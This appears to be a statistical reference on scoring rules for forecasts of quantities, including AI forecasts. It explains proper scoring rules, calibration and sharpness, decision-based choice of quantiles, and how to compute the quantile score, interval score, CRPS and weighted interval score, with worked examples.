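# Choosing a scoring rule for AI forecasts of quantities

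## Forecasts of quantities and what it means to score them

A forecast of a quantity is a prediction of a number, such as the height of a river on Thursday, next week's hospital admissions or the price of wheat in March. Weather services, banks and health agencies have long made these forecasts with physical and statistical models. AI systems now make them too, often several for the same quantity. To decide which one to rely on, people need a scoring rule, which is a formula that compares each forecast with what happened and gives it a number. Some statisticians write scores as rewards and others as penalties. In this report every score is a penalty, or loss, so lower is better.

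### The forms a forecast can take

The simplest forecast of tomorrow's highest temperature in a town is a single number, such as 20 °C, which is easy to pass on but doesn't show how far off it may be. A forecaster (a person, a model or an AI system) can instead give a quantile, the value that the temperature stays at or below with a stated probability. If the 0.9-quantile is 23.8 °C, there is a 10% chance of a higher temperature, according to the forecast. Two quantiles make a prediction interval, such as "between 15.1 and 24.9 °C, with 90% probability".

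Weather services often forecast with an ensemble, a set of simulated outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) describes how a service perturbs its best estimate of the current state of the atmosphere, runs a weather model forward from each version, and treats the results as a sample of tomorrow's possible weather. The fullest form of forecast is a predictive distribution, which gives a probability to every possible value.

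There are two usual ways to show a predictive distribution. The density is a curve that stands high where probability clusters, and the area under it between two temperatures is the probability of landing between them. The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, gives for each temperature the probability of that temperature or a lower one, so it climbs from 0 to 1. For a bell curve centred on 20 °C with a standard deviation of 3 degrees, the two look like this:

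| Temperature (°C) | Density (probability per degree) | CDF (probability of this value or lower) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.018 | 0.02 |
| 17 | 0.081 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.133 | 0.50 |
| 23 | 0.081 | 0.84 |
| 26 | 0.018 | 0.98 |

Anyone who has the distribution can compute the simpler forms from it. For example, the 0.9-quantile is the temperature at which the CDF reaches 0.9. But no one can recover the distribution from a simpler form such as the mean, because infinitely many distributions have a mean of 20 °C.

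AI systems issue forecasts in different forms. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel, 2026) studies models that predict one column of a table from the others after seeing some example rows. One of these, TabPFN, issues a histogram density, while another, TabICLv2, issues a set of quantiles. The usual benchmarks for such models mainly score the single-number prediction, which can leave out important information. When outcomes fall into two separate clusters, for example, even a perfect forecast of the mean may be a value between them that never occurs.

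### Consistent scoring functions and proper scoring rules

A scoring function S(x, y) gives the loss for a single-number forecast x when the outcome is y. The most familiar is squared error, (x − y)². A scoring function is consistent for a feature of a distribution, such as its mean, if a forecaster who believes in a distribution F minimizes their expected loss by reporting that feature of F. It is strictly consistent if no other report does as well. Squared error is strictly consistent for the mean, and absolute error is consistent for the median, the value with half the probability on either side. Infinitely many other scoring functions are also consistent for each of these features.

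A scoring rule S(F, y) does the same job for a whole predictive distribution F. It is proper if, whenever the outcome Y really follows F,

E[S(F, Y)] ≤ E[S(G, Y)] for every alternative forecast G,

where E stands for the expected value, the long-run average. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when G is the same distribution as F. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, the idea goes back to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". John McCarthy, better known as the designer of the programming language Lisp, first stated the condition clearly in 1956.

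Under a proper rule, a forecaster cannot improve her expected score by reporting something other than what she believes. This matters just as much for AI models, because developers often train them to minimize their average score. If the rule is strictly proper and there is enough data, that average is lowest when the model forecasts the true distribution.

Outside simulations, nobody sees the true distribution. An evaluator has the forecast and one outcome per case, so she averages the loss over many cases and prefers the forecaster with the lower average.

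### Calibration and sharpness

One way to judge a forecaster is to measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster issues many 90% intervals, about nine in ten outcomes should fall inside them. A common check is to compute each forecast's CDF at the outcome. For a calibrated forecaster, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

Gneiting and colleagues show in a simulation how little this check establishes. In each of 10,000 rounds, the simulation draws a number μ from a bell curve around zero, then draws the outcome from a bell curve of variance 1 around μ. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues the correct distribution. The climatological forecaster ignores μ and issues the long-run distribution of outcomes every time, like someone who gives the July average as the forecast for each day in July. The "unfocused" forecaster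 knows μ but mixes the correct distribution with a copy shifted at random one unit up or down. The Hamill forecaster, named after the meteorologist, assigns each round at random to one of three students, whose forecasts are all flawed.

All four forecasters pass. Their 90% intervals contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of outcomes, and their CDF values were spread almost evenly. But the average width of those intervals ranged from 3.29 units for the ideal forecaster to 4.65 for the climatological forecaster. The forecasters differ in sharpness, the concentration of the predictive distribution, which depends only on the forecast.

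Sharpness alone is even less useful than calibration alone. A forecaster who puts all the probability on one value is as sharp as possible but almost always wrong. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend the sharpest forecast among those that are calibrated. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate why calibration isn't enough with a huge, vague interval that is "perfectly calibrated". That description is a little loose, because a 90% interval that always contains the outcome is miscalibrated. The climatological forecaster is a better illustration, because its probabilities are right but of little use to anyone planning for tomorrow.

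Proper scoring rules combine the two properties in one number. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures the squared gap between the forecast CDF and the outcome, and the log score is minus the logarithm of the forecast density at the outcome. In the same simulation, both scores ranked the ideal forecaster first and the climatological one last.

### Five forecasters and a score that picks the wrong one

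A scoring rule can look sensible without being proper. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) describes an experiment in which part of the correct ranking of forecasters is known in advance. A product fails after X + Y + Z months, where X, Y and Z are independent random durations that average three, two and one months. Five forecasters each give a predictive distribution for the failure time of each of 10,000 products. LowInfoLucy knows only the long-run distribution, ModInfoMuli knows X for each product, and HighInfoHannah knows X and Y. All three use what they know correctly. PessimisticPenny and OptimisticOmar also know X and Y, but Penny wrongly believes that Z averages half a month, and Omar that it averages three months.

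So Hannah must beat everyone, and Muli must beat Lucy. The mean scores were:

| Forecaster | Knows | View of what remains | CRPS | Log score | Linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowInfoLucy | long-run distribution | correct | 1.374 | 2.275 | −0.122 |
| ModInfoMuli | X | correct | 0.949 | 1.858 | −0.186 |
| HighInfoHannah | X and Y | correct | 0.495 | 0.992 | −0.502 |
| PessimisticPenny | X and Y | too short | 0.576 | 1.290 | −0.670 |
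| OptimisticOmar | X and Y | too long | 1.001 | 1.429 | −0.251 |

CRPS and the log score, both strictly proper, recover the known order, but the linear score wrongly puts Penny first. The linear score is minus the density that the forecast gave to the outcome, which sounds reasonable because a forecast scores better when it gave more probability to what happened.

Z follows an exponential distribution, with a density that is highest at zero and decays at a rate of 1 per month. If a forecaster claims a decay rate of r, the expected linear score is −r/(1 + r), where lower is better. Hannah, with r = 1, expects −1/2, and Penny, with r = 2, expects −2/3. The score keeps improving as r grows, so the linear score rewards a forecaster most for claiming that the product will fail as soon as Y is over. The expected log score is r − ln r, which is lowest at the true rate, r = 1.

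A good rule can also fail when evaluators misapply it. Absolute error is consistent for the median, but suppose the five forecasters submit their means. Penny then beats Hannah, 0.706 to 0.729. The failure times are skewed, so the true mean is above the true median, and because Penny guesses low, her mean happens to be closer to the true median. When everyone submits medians, Hannah wins again, 0.686 to 0.754.

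Or suppose the evaluator checks after four months and computes CRPS only for the 21% of products that have already failed. Penny again scores better, because she always predicts early failure and only early failures are scored. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal for survival forecasts with incomplete follow-up. Some scores whose weights depend on the forecast being tested gave a wrong forecast a lower loss than the true distribution.

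### Two proper rules, two winners

The table also shows that two strictly proper scoring rules can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders, which is the problem the rest of this reference deals with. CRPS ranks Muli ahead of Omar (0.949 to 1.001), while the log score ranks Omar ahead of Muli (1.429 to 1.858). With 10,000 cases, both differences are statistically significant.

Muli knows less than Omar but reasons correctly, while Omar has a bad bias. Taggart and colleagues find that the better forecaster depends on the date one cares about. Omar's forecasts are better for someone who needs the probability of failure by a date within roughly the first six and a half months, and Muli's are better beyond seven months. Properness guarantees that the true distribution comes first, but it doesn't fix the order of the wrong ones, and real forecasts are all wrong to some degree. Waghmare and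 Ziegel add that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently "even for infinite amounts of data".

### When the rankings must agree

In one important case, the choice of proper rule makes no difference to the order of the forecasters. A forecaster is ideal if she issues the correct distribution given the information she has. *The role of the information set for forecasting* (Holzmann and Eulert, 2014) proves that if two forecasters are ideal, and one knows everything the other knows and possibly more, then the better-informed one has an expected score at least as good under every proper rule. Given what she knows, her distribution is the true one, so by properness no other forecast, including her rival's, has a lower expected loss. This holds in every situation she may face, so it holds on average. Lucy, Muli and Hannah are ideal forecasters related in this way.

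Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster with extra information can tie with one who lacks it only if that information never changes the distribution. Single-number forecasts can tie even when it does. Holzmann and Eulert give an example in which a coin flip decides between a narrow and a wide distribution that have the same quantile at some level. A forecaster who sees the coin and one who does not will report the same quantile at that level and get the same quantile score, although the first knows much more about the risk.

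However, the theorem has three strict requirements, which Patton (2019) lists in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*: one forecaster must have all the information the other has, both models must be correctly specified, and neither may have estimation error, the error that comes from fitting a model to limited data. He shows that violating any one of these is enough to make the ranking depend on the score.

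His example of estimation error is close to the situation of anyone who trains a model. A series depends on its own last five values. One model uses all five, so it has the right form, but it must estimate its coefficients from 36 months of data. The other uses only two, so it has the wrong form but fewer coefficients to estimate. The five-value model scores better under squared error, but the two-value model scores better under some other scoring functions that are also consistent for the mean.

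When two forecasters have different information, the choice of scoring function can change which one scores better, even if both reason perfectly. In another of Patton's examples, one forecaster sees a signal that moves the quantity up or down by one unit in every period. The other sees only a warning of a crisis that occurs 5% of the time and lowers the quantity by five units. A scoring function that emphasises low values favours the forecaster who sees the crisis warning, while one that emphasises high values favours the other.

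Patton also looks at real forecasts of US inflation from 1982 to 2016. Under squared error, the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts score best, followed by a survey of professional forecasters and then a survey of consumers. The order changes under other scoring functions that are consistent for the mean. None of these differences is statistically significant, so the simulations are the stronger evidence.

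Rankings can agree even when the three requirements are not met, so *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) overstates the case in saying that they agree only under those requirements. Krüger and Ziegel (2018), in *Generic Conditions for Forecast Dominance*, give a simple counterexample for forecasts of the mean. Let the outcome be the sum of four independent random numbers with the same distribution and a mean of zero. One forecaster knows the first two and another knows the third. Neither one's information contains the other's, yet the first forecaster has the lower expected loss under every scoring function that is consistent for the mean. Krüger and Ziegel also find agreement in some cases where forecasters are biased or noisy. The three requirements therefore guarantee agreement, but without them it has to be checked case by case.

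Competing AI systems will rarely meet the requirements, because they learn from finite data and often draw on different inputs. In such cases, Patton advises telling forecasters in advance which scoring function will decide the ranking. Naming only the feature of interest, such as the mean, leaves infinitely many consistent scoring functions, which may rank the forecasts differently.

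## Deciding what to ask the forecaster for

Patton's advice to announce the scoring function in advance leaves open which one to announce. That choice starts with the decision the forecast will inform. Many decisions depend on a single feature of the predictive distribution, and the consequences of being wrong determine which feature.

### How much to stock

Suppose that a hospital pharmacy orders a drug with a short shelf life once a week. Each dose it runs short costs a euros, the price of an emergency delivery, and each dose left over costs b euros, because the pharmacy must throw it away. If the pharmacist orders x doses and demand turns out to be y, the cost is

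a(y − x) if y > x, and b(x − y) if y ≤ x.

Now consider one more dose. Let F be the CDF of demand. With probability 1 − F(x) the pharmacy needs the extra dose and saves a. With probability F(x) the dose goes to waste and costs b. The extra dose therefore changes the expected cost by

bF(x) − a(1 − F(x)) = (a + b)F(x) − a.

This is negative while F(x) is below a/(a + b), so the pharmacist should keep adding doses until F(x) reaches that value. The best order is the a/(a + b) quantile of demand.

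If a pharmacy loses €9 for each dose it is short and €1 for each dose left over, its best order is the 0.9-quantile of its demand forecast. Suppose the forecast for weekly demand is a bell curve centred on 100 doses with a standard deviation of 20. The 0.9-quantile is then about 126 doses. Ordering that many leaves the pharmacy short one week in ten and costs it about €35 a week on average. Ordering the mean, 100 doses, leaves it short half the time and costs about €80 a week.

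The best order can also lie below the mean. A newsagent who buys a magazine for $5 and sells it for $7 loses $2 of profit on each missed sale and $5 on each unsold copy, so she should order the 2/7 quantile. If her demand has a mean of 50 copies and a standard deviation of 20, that is about 39 copies.

A forecast of average demand is not enough for either of them. The pharmacist should ask for the 0.9-quantile and score it using her own costs. Dividing those costs by a + b doesn't change how forecasts compare, and it gives a penalty of α for each unit short and 1 − α for each unit over, where α = a/(a + b). This is the quantile score at level α. Its average over past weeks is proportional to the pharmacy's average loss.

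### Other decisions, other features

The same reasoning covers several common cases:

| What errors cost | What to ask for | Matching scoring function |
|---|---|---|
| The square of the error | Mean | Squared error |
| The same per unit in both directions | Median | Absolute error |
| a per unit short, b per unit over | a/(a + b) quantile | Quantile score |
| A fixed loss if the quantity passes a threshold and nobody has acted | Probability of passing the threshold, or a quantile | Cost of the yes-or-no decision |

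The first row holds because the expected squared error of a forecast x is the variance of the outcome plus (x − mean)², which is smallest when x is the mean. The second row is the stock problem with a = b.

An example for the last row is a town that can close a floodgate for €10,000. If it leaves the gate open and the river tops the wall, the damage is €100,000. Closing the gate pays when the probability of topping the wall is above 10%, or equivalently when the 0.9-quantile of the river level is above the top of the wall. Everyone behind a four-metre wall can use the probability that the river passes four metres, whatever their costs. The 0.9-quantile works for walls of any height, but only where closing the gate costs a tenth of the damage. The loss in one such yes-or-no decision is called an elementary score. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) builds every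 consistent scoring function for a mean or a quantile from elementary scores.

### Why "your best forecast" is a bad request

People often ask for a forecast without saying which feature of the distribution they want, and choose an error measure afterwards. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that requesting "some" single-number forecast and scoring it with "some" function "is not a meaningful endeavor". A forecaster whose predictive distribution is skewed could reasonably report several different numbers, and she can't tell which will score well unless she knows the scoring function.

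His simulation shows how badly this can go. It generates 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset, each the square of a bell-curve number whose variance changes from day to day. The statistician knows the variance and reports the true mean. The optimist always says 5, and the pessimist always says 0.05. Mr. Bayes knows exactly what the statistician knows, but he also knows the scoring function and reports whatever minimizes his expected loss. The mean scores were:

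| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Mr. Bayes | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Percentage error divides the absolute error by the outcome, and relative error divides it by the forecast. Apart from Mr. Bayes, the pessimist scores best on absolute and percentage error and the optimist scores best on relative error, although both ignore the asset. Mr. Bayes has the best or joint-best score on all four measures, but only by giving a different forecast for each. If the day's true mean is m, he reports m for squared error, 0.455m for absolute error, 2.366m for relative error and a number just above zero for percentage error.

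That last answer matters because percentage error is widely used. In three of the four business surveys that Gneiting summarises, it was the most common of the measures compared, used by 44% to 52% of respondents. Suppose demand is equally likely to be 50 or 150. A forecast of 100 has an expected percentage error of 67%, while a forecast of 50 has one of 33%, so a company that ties its planners' pay to this measure gives them a reason to forecast low.

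The evaluator can fix this by publishing the scoring function beforehand, as Patton advises, or by naming the feature she wants and using a scoring function that is consistent for it. If a competition uses scoring functions that are consistent for different features, Gneiting recommends letting participants submit a separate forecast for each. The same applies to AI models, because the training loss determines which feature a model learns to report. If a leaderboard uses squared error to rank some models trained on squared error and others trained on absolute error, it is comparing forecasts of the mean with forecasts of the median.

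The argument matters most for skewed quantities, such as rainfall, sales and insurance losses. It is weaker for symmetric distributions with a single peak, because their mean and median are equal. It is also much weaker when a system can issue a full predictive distribution, since each user can then read off the feature they need.

### Features that no score can elicit

Asking for a feature helps only if some scoring function rewards forecasters for reporting it. A feature is elicitable if at least one scoring function is strictly consistent for it. The mean and the quantiles are elicitable, but some widely used features are not.

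Gneiting gives a test, which he credits to work by Osband in 1985. If two distributions have the same value of an elicitable feature, every mixture of them must have that value too. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the expected losses under its parts, so a report that is best for both parts is also best for the mixture. Variance fails the test because an outcome that is certainly 0 and one that is certainly 10 both have zero variance, but a coin flip between them has a variance of 25.

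Expected shortfall, the average loss beyond a given quantile, fails as well. Take the average of the worst 10% of losses:

- Investment A loses exactly 10, so its expected shortfall is 10.
- Investment B loses 20 with probability 5% and otherwise nothing. Half of its worst 10% of cases are losses of 20 and half are zero, so its expected shortfall is also 10.
- If a coin flip decides between A and B, a loss of 20 has a probability of 2.5% and a loss of 10 has a probability of 50%. The worst 10% of cases now average 12.5.

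Any scoring function that makes 10 the best report for both A and B also makes 10 a best report for a coin flip between them, where the expected shortfall is 12.5. This is awkward for bank regulators, because the Basel 3 capital rules rely on expected shortfall.

The way out is to ask for two numbers. Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting (2015), in *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk*, show that scoring functions exist for the pair made up of the expected shortfall and the quantile where the tail begins, which bankers call value at risk. To see why the quantile helps, let p be the probability of the tail (10% above) and define

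m(q) = q + E[max(Y − q, 0)]/p.

Raising q by one unit adds 1 to the first term and subtracts about (1 − F(q))/p from the second. These changes cancel when 1 − F(q) = p, so m(q) is lowest at the (1 − p)-quantile, where it equals the expected shortfall.

One joint score, from the family as Ziegel, Krüger and colleagues (2017), in *Murphy Diagrams*, write it, but with signs changed so that larger values of y are larger losses, is

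S(q, s, y) = exp(−s) · (q + max(y − q, 0)/p − s − 1),

where q is the reported quantile and s the reported expected shortfall. For any q, the expected score is lowest at s = m(q), where it equals −exp(−m(q)). That value is lowest when m(q) is as small as possible, which means that q must be the true quantile and s the true expected shortfall. Nobody can split this score into one part for q and another for s. Two quantiles are easier to handle, because an evaluator can score each separately.

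The restriction applies only to comparing forecasts. As Fissler and colleagues point out, a regulator does not need a scoring function to test whether one bank's expected shortfall forecasts are correct, but such a test does not show whether another model would have done better.

### Realised cost or a general rule

A user who knows her costs could skip these questions, make her decisions using each system's forecasts, and compare the resulting costs. According to *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2025), the cost of the action that looks best under a forecast is itself a proper scoring rule, as long as the costs are bounded. Forecasters therefore still do best by reporting honestly, and the choice is between a proper rule made for one user and a general-purpose one such as the CRPS.

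Forecasts that score about the same on a general rule can differ in their value for a particular decision. Raeth and Ludwig compared the physics-based ensemble of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts with an AI model, ArchesWeatherGen, on European weather in 2021. The two had similar CRPS values for temperature. The researchers then simulated growers deciding whether to protect crops from frost, varying the temperature that kills the crop and the relative cost of protection. With forecasts 15 days ahead, using the AI model instead of the ensemble lowered costs by up to 15% for crops that only severe cold damages, but raised them by up to 11% for more sensitive crops. These percentages are rough because they are the extremes from many simulated growers, and because the study checked each model against a different record of the observed weather.

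However, realised cost is a noisy measure. If one system puts the chance of a flood at 12% and another at 60%, the town described above closes its gate either way and pays the same amount. The two systems lead to different costs only on days when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of 10%, and there may be few such days in a year.

*Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which scores were only loosely related to payoffs. The study ranked forecasting models for a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and risks a penalty if it produces more or less than its bid. It measured how well several scores reproduced the ranking by payoff, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The median τ was −0.16 for the log score and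 0.09 for squared error. Two scores that the paper proposes, which average the costs over a plausible range of decisions, both reached 0.16. Schneider and colleagues correctly call this the strongest and most stable agreement, but 0.16 is weak, and the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles includes zero for every score they tried. Payoffs also depend on market prices that are unknown at the time of bidding, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

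Realised cost can also be hard to obtain. Rerunning the whole decision process for each candidate system takes time and money, and the costs may be secret. Raeth and Ludwig could not find any weather-dependent decision whose costs had been written down as a formula, and suggest that real costs are often commercially or politically sensitive. Finally, the result applies to one user. A weather service has thousands, and the frost example shows that two growers with different crops can need different models.

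So a user with simple, stable costs, like the pharmacist, should score forecasts by those costs, which amounts to using the quantile score. A provider with many users is better off asking for a full distribution and scoring it with a general rule.

### Learning a score from past results

Some users fall between these two cases. They have records of what their decisions earned or cost, but the process behind the results is too complicated to turn into a scoring formula. Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull (2025), in *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value*, propose learning the score from those records. They start with the CRPS and let a neural network adjust it in two ways:

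1. The network stretches or compresses the scale of the quantity, applying the same increasing function to the forecast and the outcome. Where it stretches the scale, errors count for more. The result is a threshold-weighted CRPS, in which the weight at each value is the slope of the stretching function.
2. It multiplies the score by a positive number and adds a constant, to bring it into the units of the user's results.

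Training finds the adjustments that minimize the squared error between the score and the recorded result of each decision. Shahroudi and colleagues allow only these two kinds of adjustment because both keep the score strictly proper. Once the network has learned the weights, an evaluator can score a new system without running the decision process again.

In the first test, the researchers generated the "results" from a threshold-weighted CRPS with weights they had chosen, and the network recovered those weights almost perfectly. This only checks that the training works, because the method could represent the right answer.

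In the second test, a seafood distributor decides each month how much tuna to buy, using a demand forecast from exponential smoothing, a standard statistical method. The researchers trained the network on 120 months of data and tested it on another 24. On average over two subsets of the data, τ between the score and the profit rose from 0.15 for the plain CRPS to 0.73 for the learned score. The average gap between score and profit fell from €2.18 million to €0.64 million. The paper describes the rise in τ as a 58% improvement, but it is an absolute increase of 0.58.

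The result is a weaker guide to choosing between AI systems than it looks. All the forecasts came from one method, so τ measures whether the score ranks *months* in the same order as the profits do. The experiment did not test whether the score ranks *forecasters* correctly, which is what someone choosing a system needs to know. The appendix also sets the purchase price of the tuna at 2.5 times the selling price, in which case it would be best to order none. Presumably the two prices are swapped in the text.

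A more basic problem is that no choice of weights can make a threshold-weighted CRPS match the distributor's costs exactly. The distributor faces the pharmacist's problem, so each month its loss compared with perfect foresight is proportional to a quantile score, at a level that the prices determine. A threshold-weighted CRPS can emphasise some amounts of tuna over others, but it can't single out one quantile level. For this problem, the calculation with a and b gives a better score than the network can, and it needs no training data. The method is more promising for decisions without such a formula, such as scheduling a power plant, if the user has enough past results to learn from.

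## How the quantile, interval, CRPS and log scores are computed

An evaluator who has chosen a score, as the pharmacist chose the quantile score, still has to compute it, and her choices along the way can change the result. One forecast is enough to show how each score works. Suppose a system forecasts tomorrow's highest temperature in a town as a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C. According to this forecast, the chance of reaching 13 °C is about 7%, the chance of reaching 15 °C is 0.6%, and the chance of reaching 20 °C is about one in 3.5 million. These are the scores if each of those temperatures occurs:

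| Outcome (°C) | Quantile score, 0.9-quantile | Interval score, 90% interval | CRPS | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.39 | 6.58 | 1.99 | 2.74 |
| 15 | 2.19 | 40.8 | 3.88 | 4.74 |
| 20 | 6.69 | 140.8 | 8.87 | 14.11 |

The columns have different scales, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

### The quantile score

For a forecast q of the quantile at level p, the quantile score is

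QS(q, y) = p(y − q) if y > q, and (1 − p)(q − y) if y ≤ q.

The 0.9-quantile of the temperature forecast is 12.56 °C, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. An outcome of 13 °C is 0.44 degrees above the quantile, so its penalty is 0.9 × 0.44 ≈ 0.39. The penalty for an outcome of 15 °C is 0.9 × 2.44 ≈ 2.19. An outcome of 10 °C is 2.56 degrees below the quantile, but its penalty is only 0.1 × 2.56 ≈ 0.26.

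Some authors double this score, including Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*. Doubling doesn't change any ranking, but it can mislead someone who compares scores from two publications.

### The interval score

If a forecast consists of a prediction interval, the usual choice is the interval score, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, recommend because it takes account of both width and coverage. Let l and u be the ends of the interval, and let α be the probability of falling outside it, with α/2 on each side. The score is

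IS(l, u, y) = (u − l) + (2/α) · max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) · max(y − u, 0).

The 90% interval of the temperature forecast runs from 6.71 to 13.29 °C, a width of 6.58. Any outcome inside the interval, such as 10 °C or 13 °C, scores just the width, 6.58. Because α is 0.1, each degree outside the interval adds 20 to the score. An outcome of 15 °C is 1.71 degrees above the interval and scores 6.58 + 20 × 1.71 = 40.8. An outcome of 20 °C is 6.71 degrees above it and scores 140.8.

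The factor 2/α makes the score proper, by the same reasoning as with the pharmacist's extra dose. Raising u by a small step adds the length of that step to the width, but reduces the penalty by 2/α times that length whenever the outcome lies above u. The forecaster therefore does best to put u at the 1 − α/2 quantile and, likewise, l at the α/2 quantile.

Both ends of the interval are quantiles, and the interval score is the sum of their quantile scores multiplied by 2/α. For an outcome inside the interval, the quantile scores are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y). They add up to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width. For an outcome above u, the quantile scores are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u). They add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty, (2/α)(y − u). For an outcome of 15 °C, the quantile scores are 0.414 for the lower end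 and 1.625 for the upper end. Their sum is 2.039, and multiplying by 20 gives an interval score of 40.8.

### Three forms of the CRPS

The quantile score uses one point of the predictive distribution and the interval score uses two, while the CRPS uses all of it. *A Hydrologist's Guide to the CRPS*, a memo from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, calls the CRPS vital but still unintuitive for many users. It is easier to understand as a long series of yes-or-no questions.

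**Thresholds.** For any temperature x, the forecast CDF gives the probability that the outcome is x or lower. Once the day is over, the right answer is either 1 (it was) or 0 (it was not). The CRPS squares the gap between the forecast probability and the right answer, then adds up the squares over all x:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx,

where 1{x ≥ y} is 1 when x is at or above the outcome and 0 otherwise. For an outcome of 15 °C, the sum is easy to approximate with strips one degree wide:

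| Threshold x (°C) | Forecast probability of x or lower | Right answer | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.000 |
| 6.5 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 7.5 | 0.106 | 0 | 0.011 |
| 8.5 | 0.227 | 0 | 0.051 |
| 9.5 | 0.401 | 0 | 0.161 |
| 10.5 | 0.599 | 0 | 0.358 |
| 11.5 | 0.773 | 0 | 0.598 |
| 12.5 | 0.894 | 0 | 0.800 |
| 13.5 | 0.960 | 0 | 0.921 |
| 14.5 | 0.988 | 0 | 0.976 |

The squared gaps add up to 3.88, and thresholds outside this range add almost nothing. For a threshold-weighted CRPS, the evaluator multiplies each squared gap by a weight w(x) before adding them up. If she gives thresholds above 12 °C a weight of 1 and all others 0, only the last three rows count, and the score is 2.70.

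**Quantile levels.** The CRPS is also twice the average quantile score over all levels:

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ QS(q_p, y) dp, with p running from 0 to 1,

where q_p is the forecast quantile at level p. With only ten levels (0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95), the quantile scores for 15 °C average 1.97, which gives 3.93 instead of 3.88. An evaluator can also attach weights to the levels. Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026), in *ScoringBench*, a benchmark for models such as TabPFN, use the weight p² to emphasise high quantiles and (1 − p)² to emphasise low ones.

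**Distances.** Finally, let X and X′ be two independent random draws from the forecast distribution. Then

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|.

The first term is the average distance from a draw to the outcome, and the second is half the average distance between two draws. For the temperature forecast, the second term is 1.13 whatever the outcome. The first is 3.12, 5.01 and 10.00 for the three outcomes, so the scores are 1.99, 3.88 and 8.87.

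If the forecast is a single number, the second term is zero and the CRPS becomes the absolute error. Gneiting and Raftery point out that this allows a direct comparison between single-number and probabilistic forecasts. A forecast of exactly 10 °C would score 3, 5 and 10 for the three outcomes, about one point worse each time than the normal forecast. It would do better only if the temperature turned out close to 10 °C. At exactly 10 °C, it would score 0 and the normal forecast 0.47.

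The three forms agree because they respond in the same way when the outcome moves. Suppose the outcome rises by a tiny amount from y:

- In the threshold form, the right answer changes from 1 to 0 at the thresholds it has just passed, so the squared gap there changes from (1 − F(y))² to F(y)². The difference is 2F(y) − 1.
- In the quantile form, the outcome moves away from all quantiles at levels below F(y), which adds F(y)² in total, and towards all those above, which subtracts (1 − F(y))². The difference is again 2F(y) − 1.
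- In the distance form, the outcome moves away from a share F(y) of the draws and towards the rest, so the rate is 2F(y) − 1 once more.

The three forms can therefore differ only by a constant, which is zero because they all have the same average, ½ E|X − X′|, when outcomes follow F.

The rate 2F(y) − 1 also explains how the CRPS treats large misses. It is 0.87 at 13 °C, 0.99 at 15 °C and practically 1 at 20 °C, so beyond the bulk of the forecast each extra degree of error adds one point. For a normal forecast there is an exact formula, with z = (y − μ)/σ, where Φ and φ are the CDF and density of the standard normal distribution:

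CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ].

For large misses in either direction, this is close to |y − μ| − 0.56σ.

### The weighted interval score

Epidemic forecasters often submit a set of intervals instead of a full distribution. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collects forecasts of deaths and hospital admissions in the United States, asks each team for a median and 11 central intervals, with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. These amount to 23 quantiles. Bracher and colleagues combine them into the weighted interval score, or WIS:

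WIS = [ ½|y − m| + Σ (α_k/2) · IS_k ] / (K + ½),

where m is the median, K is the number of intervals, and IS_k is the interval score of the interval with probability α_k of falling outside. The weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k in the interval score, so a unit outside any of the intervals costs the same.

Each interval score is the rescaled sum of two quantile scores, so the WIS is twice the average of the 23 quantile scores. This approximates the CRPS, which can be written as the same average over infinitely many evenly spaced levels. The Hub's levels are not quite evenly spaced because teams also report the 0.01, 0.025, 0.975 and 0.99 quantiles, so the tails count slightly more than in the CRPS.

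For the temperature forecast, the WIS is 1.75, 3.50 and 8.50, compared with a CRPS of 1.99, 3.88 and 8.87, so an evaluator should not compare one system's WIS with another's CRPS. The approximation matters less when every system is scored the same way. Across 26 models from a US flu forecasting challenge in the 2016/17 season, Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between the average WIS and the average CRPS.

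The WIS also splits into parts that are easy to interpret. Of the 3.50 points at 15 °C, 0.43 come from the widths of the intervals and 3.08 from forecasting too low (the parts do not sum exactly because of rounding).

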